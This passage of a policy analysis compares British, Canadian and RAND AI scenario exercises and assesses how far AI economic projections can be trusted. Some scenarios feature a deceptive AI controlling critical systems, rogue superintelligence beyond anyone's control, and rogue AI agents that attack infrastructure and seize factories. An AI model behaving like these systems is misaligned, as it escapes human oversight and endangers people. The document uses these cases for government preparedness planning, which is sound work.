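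None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption, though the office acknowledges that this could happen if laws, habits or high costs held firms back. Such a scenario would be a useful addition because several of the economic assessments expect AI to improve much faster than firms adopt it.

### The five futures for Britain

| | Growth | Jobs | Security | Profits and dependence |
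| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Slightly higher, after a fall in AI share prices in 2028 | Losses mostly in junior roles | Defences generally keep pace with attacks | Price competition keeps AI affordable |
| Open Frontier | Higher, but uneven between sectors | Layoffs in technology, finance and professional services; most people find work, often for less pay | AI runs weeks-long cyberattacks, and rogue systems cause outages | Less dependence on the US, more Chinese influence abroad |
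| Augmented Growth | Back to the rates of the early 2000s | Stable unemployment, rising real wages | AI defences stop most large threats | American firms lead, but Britain stays close to the frontier |
| Transformation Economy | Lower, because demand falls | Unemployment at recession levels; half of those replaced find new work | AI is mostly controllable, but serious misuse continues | Two American companies dominate, and profits go abroad |
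| Take-Off | As fast as in the post-war boom | Unemployment above recession levels | A deceptive AI controls critical systems during an arms race | A partnership between the US government and AI companies controls the best models |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI capability and similar adoption, but the first leads to a boom and the second to mass unemployment. In Augmented Growth, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and people stay in charge of most tasks. The economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and those who lose their jobs spend less, which almost cancels the expected growth. The British scenario includes this fall in demand as an assumption rather than a calculation, and the Anthropic Institute's model leaves it out.

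In Take-Off, even more people lose their jobs, but the economy grows rapidly because wealthy owners spend freely and companies invest heavily in British AI infrastructure. Whether mass job losses come with a slump or a boom therefore depends on how much of their profit owners spend or invest in Britain. The scenarios include no figure for this, but a finance ministry could try to estimate it.

### Why the scenarios have no British policy response and no odds

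The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own. If the Transformation Economy scenario already included a large retraining programme, a department testing another one would count part of the benefit twice. Leaving policy out makes the outcomes worse than a forecast would show. In the first edition, the office called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. British policy is also hard to leave out entirely. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, agree on shared safety standards.

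The office argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The scenarios also overlap, and one could turn into another, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 percent.

Any exact combination of outcomes would also be unlikely. If six independent outcomes each had an even chance, all six would occur together only 1.6 percent of the time. People tend to judge detailed scenarios as more likely than general ones, because details make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and then break relations with the United States, and another group how likely a break was for any reason. The first group gave higher estimates. Officials who read a vivid account of Take-Off could overestimate its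 likelihood in the same way.

### A retraining scheme in two of the futures

Suppose the British government plans to retrain 100,000 office workers a year to supervise AI systems, at £10,000 each, or £1 billion a year. To test a policy like this, the Government Office for Science recommends working out what would help or hinder it in each future scenario, who would gain or lose, and what the government should change now.

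In Augmented Growth, the training scheme works well. Firms want people to direct teams of AI agents, and new jobs appear in installing and checking AI. The main risk is wasting money on training that employers short of skilled staff might have paid for themselves.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, the same course prepares people for work that is disappearing. Supervisors overrule AI less and less, and the new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. A course in care work or construction would be more useful, but only half of displaced workers find new jobs. If there are too few vacancies, training one person may simply leave someone else unemployed. Tax revenue also falls as more people need the scheme.

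The test shows that the original plan assumes firms will want human supervisors and there will be enough vacancies. It also suggests a better design, in which colleges can switch between courses. The table gives invented values for the net benefit of each place. The flexible scheme costs £1,500 more per place because colleges have to keep both courses ready.

| Course | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
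| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervising AI | +£6,000 | −£8,000 |
| Care and construction | −£1,000 | +£4,000 |
| Flexible | +£4,500 | +£2,500 |

If these were the only two possible futures, the flexible scheme would have the highest average value as long as the chance of Augmented Growth was between 21 and 88 percent, so ministers could disagree widely about the odds and still choose it.

They would also need to recognise in time which scenario was unfolding. Useful signs would be how many displaced workers find work within six months and whether firms are hiring supervisors. But in the Transformation Economy scenario, the large job losses begin only in 2029, which may leave colleges about a year to react.

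The test doesn't settle how many places to fund, because "recession-era" unemployment could mean about 8.5 percent, the British peak after the 2008 financial crisis, or nearly 12 percent, as in 1984. In a workforce of about 36 million, the difference is more than a million people. Suppose keeping colleges ready for a surge in demand cost £500 million a year and saved £3 billion in any year of mass job losses. It would be worthwhile if the chance of such a year were more than one in six, but the scenarios don't help estimate that chance.

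The Department of Health and Social Care has used the British scenarios in a similar way. It tested its plans against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it refined through interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI experts. It left out the two slow scenarios because it took advanced AI as given. That choice is reasonable, but it is a forecast, which the scenario method is meant to avoid.

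### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had prepared the scenarios in advance. They combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 futures, and chose five for 2030:

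- AI Stall: AI hardly improves but becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
- Precarious Precipice: AI outperforms people at many tasks and may be one breakthrough away from AGI.
- Hypercompetition: two or more companies or governments control superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.
- Hyperpower: only one does.
- Rogue superintelligence: nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them, so three of their five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030. They included controllable superintelligence, although they consider it very unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. In the most extreme British scenario, by comparison, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

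The Canadian and British slow scenarios contradict each other. In Canada's AI Stall, AI is barely better than in 2026, yet it transforms the economy, and the higher tax revenue pays for retraining. In Britain's Slow Burn, AI is much better than in 2026 but hardly raises growth. The Canadian scenario assumes that firms can adopt AI quickly over their existing internet connections, while in the British one, legal, social and organisational barriers slow adoption. A government that used only one of these sets could take the economic outcome as a finding about AI, when it depends on an assumption about how quickly firms adopt it.

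In discussing AI Stall, workshop participants expected job losses to cause unrest and widely available AI to make angry individuals more dangerous. In discussing Precarious Precipice, they worried that people would forget how to do essential work by hand. They also debated whether superintelligence would solve the world's main problems, since many persist for lack of political will rather than good ideas.

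Participants' own loyalties affected the results, and a group in Beijing would probably have given the opposite answers. In the scenario where the United States alone controlled superintelligence, participants discussed possible benefits as well as the danger of a nuclear first strike by a rival. Some called sole Chinese control "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and participants identified no benefits from it.

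Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their proposals into "no regrets" policies, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They place retraining in the first group, though the British example shows that a government could regret it if it taught the wrong skills. They recommend starting both groups as soon as possible because the cost is modest relative to the danger. They do not give a budget for each measure, so a finance ministry would get little help in choosing between them.

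The workshop continues to influence Canadian debate. The Network for Strategic Analysis's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites the workshop's conclusion that governments must prepare for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. It also reports that more than 30 members of parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority. Policy Horizons Canada, whose staff led two of the workshop's discussion groups, published four scenarios of its own in February 2026.

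### RAND's crisis exercises

Each of RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises covers a single emergency. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council and advising the president. They receive a briefing and choose a response, then learn how the crisis has developed and choose again. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since said that it has run hundreds of simulations.

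Three published exercises covered a cyberattack, a race with China and a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the cyberattack exercise. In the scenario, an attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

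The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they wanted to mobilise forces to stop it from attacking Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in shutting down networks. The government could not do both, so the players asked for a faster way to trace the source of such an attack. They also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

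Players also discovered practical gaps. They didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, or whether the government could shut down selected machines without stopping them all. Most of the necessary AI expertise was in private companies. Players also wanted estimates of the economic damage their emergency measures would cause. An economic model could help by estimating, before a crisis, how much a shutdown would cost per day.

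Predd and colleagues report six runs of the exercise on a race with China. The scenario began with a Chinese plan to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within a year. An American company then claimed to have reached it first and asked for government support. Players had to decide whether to believe either side's technical claims. Given the same briefing, players most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

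In the pandemic exercise, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 people took part in ten runs and ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

The exercises are good at finding missing plans, because a player who tries to shut down a network soon asks who has the authority and the equipment to do it. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because players can ask for early warning without giving up anything else. RAND also chose to include a rogue AI in the first exercise, so the players' concern about loss of control doesn't show that it is likely. Of the 50 places in that exercise's four runs, current or former government officials filled only 17, and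 analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior.

### Planning without probabilities

The Government Office for Science published its scenarios on 15 June 2026, three days after an American order had cut off foreign users of Fable 5. The scenarios included the possibility that Washington would restrict an ally's access, but several years too late and mostly in very disruptive futures. In the Take-Off scenario, the US government keeps the best models to itself from about 2029 and gives Britain and other close allies limited access months later. The office's notes on its high-adoption scenarios list continued British access as an assumption. A department that expected restrictions only in 2029 would have had no plan for them in June, and the Cabinet Office did not order its urgent assessment until August.

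Practitioners reply that they are preparing officials rather than predicting events. Smith and colleagues think the American government is more likely to develop its AGI policy in response to crises than in advance, and that it should therefore prepare plans and equipment that would help in several different crises. They use games rather than models because a model must have the relationships between factors built in, and nobody yet knows which factors matter most or how they interact. Publishing probabilities could also do harm, because officials might ignore any scenario given a 10 percent chance.

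This is a good defence of using scenarios to improve a policy's design. The flexible retraining scheme was the best choice across a wide range of odds, and finding it required no forecast. The defence is weaker when a measure is expensive and useful in only one future, because the government then has to decide whether that future is likely enough to justify the cost, even if it never states a probability.

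Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to have a plan. This is a convincing argument for making a plan, which costs little, but not for every measure in it. For example, if mass job losses had a 5 percent chance of happening in a given year, keeping the colleges ready would save an average of £150 million a year but cost £500 million.

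Some forecasters do publish odds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030. Such progress would not necessarily cause mass unemployment in Britain, but if the government used 14 percent as the chance of mass unemployment, the expected saving would be £420 million, still slightly less than the cost of the extra capacity. A minister who thought the chance was one in four would expect to save £750 million and should pay for it.

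## How far the projections can be trusted

A minister deciding whether to keep spare college places needs to know how far to trust a 14 percent chance of very rapid AI progress, or a projected GDP gain of 8 percent. Such figures can be wrong because of their inputs, the model that combines them, or events the model leaves out.

The projections depend mainly on how capable AI becomes and how fast it spreads. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, forecast in 2025 that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026, AI could solve 94 percent.

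A model can give a wrong projection even when every input is right. Hulten's theorem holds only for small cost savings. In the earlier example of a task that became 90 percent cheaper, the theorem gave a 9 percent rise in output, but the true figure could be 90 percent, ten times as high.

The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out events such as war, so a blockade of Taiwan that stopped the supply of chips in 2028 could make even its modest scenario too optimistic.

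Errors in the inputs also compound, as the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's showed. These errors are probably linked, because more capable AI can do more tasks, saves more on each one and gives firms more reason to adopt it. They are therefore less likely to offset each other than independent errors would be.

### The record on capability and revenue

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

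| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
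| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

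Forecasts look more accurate in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers a survey about the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low. The respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd expected for 2026, so the size of the error depends heavily on the forecaster.

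The misses in Todd's table also have a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasts like these would have been too high if progress had slowed again. The eighteen months of results are therefore closer to one test of forecasters' judgement than to dozens of separate tests.

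The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. But the group's August 2026 forecasts soon proved too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human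 researchers working without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this before 2029.

Much of this revision depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress did double in speed, AI's contribution was a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If the true speedup were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and the August forecasts would need much less correction.

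Ege Erdil, who worked on the GATE growth model, expects transformative AI later than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does. In a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan, but a treasury would budget very differently for the 2030s depending on whose forecast it used. Some of the disagreement will be testable soon, because Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

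### From benchmarks to GDP

Forecasting benchmark scores correctly isn't enough to forecast economic output correctly. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on tracking AI's effects, points out that benchmarks measure what is technically feasible. A firm also has to connect the AI to its own systems, which can be expensive, and pay for each use. METR's measure of task length covers mainly software and machine learning, and its best-known version requires only a 50% success rate. That may be enough for a programmer who can test the result, but it is too low for a payroll office, which has to pay all its staff correctly.

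Time saved on tasks also may not raise a firm's output. If programmers spend 30 percent of their week writing code and AI doubles their coding speed, they save 15 percent of the week and could produce about 18 percent more. But if every release has to wait for an overworked security team, the firm produces no more than before.

To project AI's effect on jobs, a forecaster also has to know which workers benefit. Rinehart (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones it makes more productive.

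Todd's results show that predicting AI's capabilities is a separate question from predicting its economic effects. Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That is only modest evidence of skill, since anyone who predicted that the economy would carry on as usual would have done equally well.

### The Federal Reserve staff review

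*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, is the most complete account of the American evidence. They published it in November but did most of the analysis in June. They found surging investment and fast-growing use, but only small effects on productivity and employment. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is yet to come.

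The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), reports many of the review's figures. Plans for new data centres exceeded $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. More than 40 percent of workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10 percent used it daily. Firms tended to use it in a few functions, such as marketing and IT, and used it relatively little in research and development, where it might contribute most to long-run growth.

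Even the current use of AI and spending on it are hard to measure. The Census Bureau finds that about 20 percent of American firms use AI, while other surveys put the figure at 58 to 78 percent, because the surveys word their questions differently and sample different firms. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, whereas Furman assumed three quarters. With Furman's figure for the extra spending, 1.3 percent of GDP, their estimate would double the direct addition to GDP from about 0.3 to 0.65 percent. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that late-November revisions to the official data raised the third-quarter figures for both AI investment and AI-related imports.

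American productivity growth has risen in recent years, and economists disagree about why. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attribute most of the rise to causes that predate generative AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of AI's effect in data revised upwards in March 2026. The timing supports the Federal Reserve economists, because AI can't explain a rise that began before firms used it. But AI could have started to contribute as the older causes faded, and national totals can't separate its effect from theirs.

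Soto and colleagues compare industries and find that labour productivity has grown faster in those highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in construction or hospitality. But the trends in both groups have been fairly steady, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

### Telling a modest path from an extreme one

Small effects in 2026 are consistent with both a modest future and the early years of an extreme one. In all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, AI does 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. With a labour share of 0.6 and a gain of 35 percent per task (0.30 in logarithms), that use would have raised total factor productivity by about 0.25 percent since ChatGPT's launch, or 0.07 percentage points a year. An effect that small would be hard to detect, because American productivity growth often changes by a whole percentage point from one year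 to the next.

The table continues this calculation, assuming that use grows at a constant rate until it reaches each scenario's level in January 2030 and that the gain per task stays at 35 percent. The second assumption understates the extreme case.

| | AI's share of tasks, modest | AI's share of tasks, extreme | Points added to TFP growth over the year, modest | Points added to TFP growth over the year, extreme |
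| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | | |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 8.1% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mid-2029 | 3.4% | 19% | 0.2 | 2.0 |

By mid-2027, AI would do nearly twice as much work on the extreme path as on the modest one, but productivity growth would differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point. That gap would become obvious in 2029.

Ordinary productivity figures in 2027 should therefore change people's forecasts very little. Suppose someone gives the extreme path a 10 percent chance and thinks ordinary figures are 95 percent likely on the modest path and 85 percent likely on the extreme one. Seeing such figures should lower their estimate for the extreme path only to about 9 percent.

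Other indicators would distinguish the paths earlier. Soto and colleagues propose many of those below. The dates are rough judgements based on the calculation above.

| Indicator | Modest path | Extreme path | When they would differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of tasks AI completes reliably | Grows mainly in software | Grows quickly in other work too | 2027 |
| Workers who use AI every day | Rises slowly from 10% | Doubles within a year or two | 2027 |
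| Use in research and core production | Stays limited | Becomes routine | 2027–28 |
| Productivity gap between exposed and other industries | Stays steady | Widens each year | 2028 |
| Weak hiring in exposed jobs | Stays concentrated among the young | Spreads to experienced staff | 2028 |
| GDP growth | Near 2% a year | Far above any recent rate | 2029 |

Investment is a poor indicator because heavy spending fits both paths, as investors might be right about future demand or might be overbuilding. A fall in spending would also be ambiguous. Soto and colleagues note that it could mean firms had enough capacity, expected lower returns or could no longer borrow cheaply. Executives' impressions are unreliable too. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that the executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured.

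Countries outside the United States need their own figures because their firms may adopt AI at a different speed. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions. Across the four countries, 69 percent of businesses reported using AI. Repeating the survey would show whether one country was falling behind, if it also measured how intensively firms used AI.

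### What GDP misses

Even a perfect forecast of GDP would leave out some of what AI does for people. If someone writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer £300, GDP falls by £300 even though they still get a will. GDP also doesn't reflect any difference in quality if the chatbot's will is worse.

Statisticians also have trouble measuring the output of paid services, because they often infer it from revenue. Suppose law firms use AI to handle 50 percent more contracts and cut their prices by 40 percent. Their revenue falls by 10 percent (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). If statisticians record the whole price cut, they find that output rose by 50 percent. If they record a cut of only 10 percent, because they treat the cheaper contracts as lower in quality, they find no growth.

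Measured productivity is temporarily distorted when firms reorganise around AI. If 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work, the firm sells less and looks less productive, although it is building something of value. When the new system starts to work, measured productivity rises by more than it should, because the earlier effort was not counted as investment. Low productivity figures in the first years could therefore be partly a sign of large changes to come.

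GDP barely reflects security. If AI makes cyberattacks worse and a government spends another 1 percent of GDP on defences just to keep the country as safe as before, that spending still counts as output. Catastrophic risks also have little effect on average GDP across possible outcomes. If AI had a 98 percent chance of raising GDP from 100 to 132 and a 2 percent chance of ending all production, average GDP would still be about 129.

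O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, plot paths for world GDP per person that range from human extinction to an intelligence explosion. They say the paths differ mainly because AI researchers tend to assume AGI will arrive, while most economists do not. They also reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries, because it uses more energy and materials and, they argue, adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. Economists dispute the claim about wellbeing, but even if it is right, a finance ministry needs to project GDP because tax revenue depends on it.

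### When policy reacts to the projection

A projection can lead a government to act, which changes the outcome and makes the projection hard to check. Suppose a finance ministry projects 12 percent unemployment, the government subsidises hiring, and unemployment peaks at 7 percent. The projection may have been wrong, or the subsidy may have worked. To find out, economists would need to estimate how high unemployment would have gone without the subsidy, perhaps by looking at a similar country that did not subsidise hiring.

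The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, has set up a task force to assess the effects of AI and other new technologies, according to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*. If a central bank lets spending grow a percentage point faster because it expects productivity growth to rise by a point, and that rise doesn't happen, the extra spending will mostly raise prices. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), who heads the San Francisco Fed, therefore wants early indicators from businesses as well as from official data.

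Investors' reactions also affect growth. Furman traced part of American growth to rising AI share prices, which depend on belief in AI's future profits. That part could reverse if the belief weakened, even if the technology kept improving.

Estimates of how the economy would have developed without AI become less certain each year. Economists can estimate AI investment by extending the pre-2023 trend and attributing the excess to AI, but Soto and colleagues warn that other changes gradually distort this comparison. Similarly, if productivity growth without AI is uncertain by 0.3 percentage points a year, the level of productivity without AI is uncertain by about 3 percent after ten years. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's total effect over a decade and almost half of Aghion and Bunel's. National data could therefore eventually rule out a very large effect but never confirm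 one as small as Acemoglu's.

### The interests behind the estimates

AI companies gain customers and investors when people expect powerful AI. Finance ministries benefit from optimistic growth assumptions, which make future debt look smaller. The AI Futures Project presents its November forecast alongside a call to pause or slow frontier development, and a forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 makes that call more urgent. Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, chose which forecasts to score.

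In Todd's comparison, though, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had no obvious stake. The leaders could see unreleased models, and this knowledge may have outweighed their bias. An interested party's figures therefore need checking, but they are not necessarily too high. Companies hold most of the data on how people use AI and how much it speeds up research, so they have considerable influence over which evidence outsiders see. A true figure can mislead if the company withholds a less convenient one.

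### Better practice

Publishing assumptions lets others find the source of a disagreement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained why they had brought forward their forecasts of AI that could replace a company's programmers, with Kokotajlo's median moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a judgement that such AI would need to complete tasks that take a person one year rather than three. At Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, which a reader who rejects the judgement can add back. Publishing assumptions doesn't make the method sound, however. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know what task length would show that AI could replace the programmers, or whether any finite length would.

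A government's projection should state its policy assumptions. Economists could then rerun it with the policies the government adopted, which would make it easier to tell a bad projection from a successful policy.

Ranges prevent readers from treating 4.3 percent as more certain than it is. But a range from a single model covers only uncertainty about that model's inputs. The AI Futures Project published full probability distributions in August and was still surprised three months later. Using several different models would help, unless they all leave out the same thing, such as war.

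Regular scoring can reveal a consistent bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. This rate is weak evidence of skill unless we know how hard the predictions were, since anyone can raise it by making safe predictions. Results also depend on how the scorer combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress at 58 to 66 percent of their scenario's pace when they averaged over categories of predictions, but a median of 84 percent when they counted each prediction separately.

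Nobody can check the accuracy of a projection for 2065 in time to use the result. A treasury could still publish its forecasts of AI use and productivity growth for each of the next three years, and explain any errors. That would improve the projection's inputs, but not the estimated risk of a rare disaster, because the disaster may not happen even if the risk is high.

Policies that work across scenarios reduce the need for accurate projections. The flexible retraining scheme works whether firms want AI supervisors or care workers, and better statistics on AI use would help in any future. Accurate projections still matter for expensive measures that take years to prepare and are worthwhile only in an extreme scenario. If mass job losses began in 2029 and a new system of income support took two years to build, the government would have to start in 2027. At that point AI would be doing perhaps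 3.4 percent of the economy's tasks instead of 1.9 percent, and GDP would still look normal.
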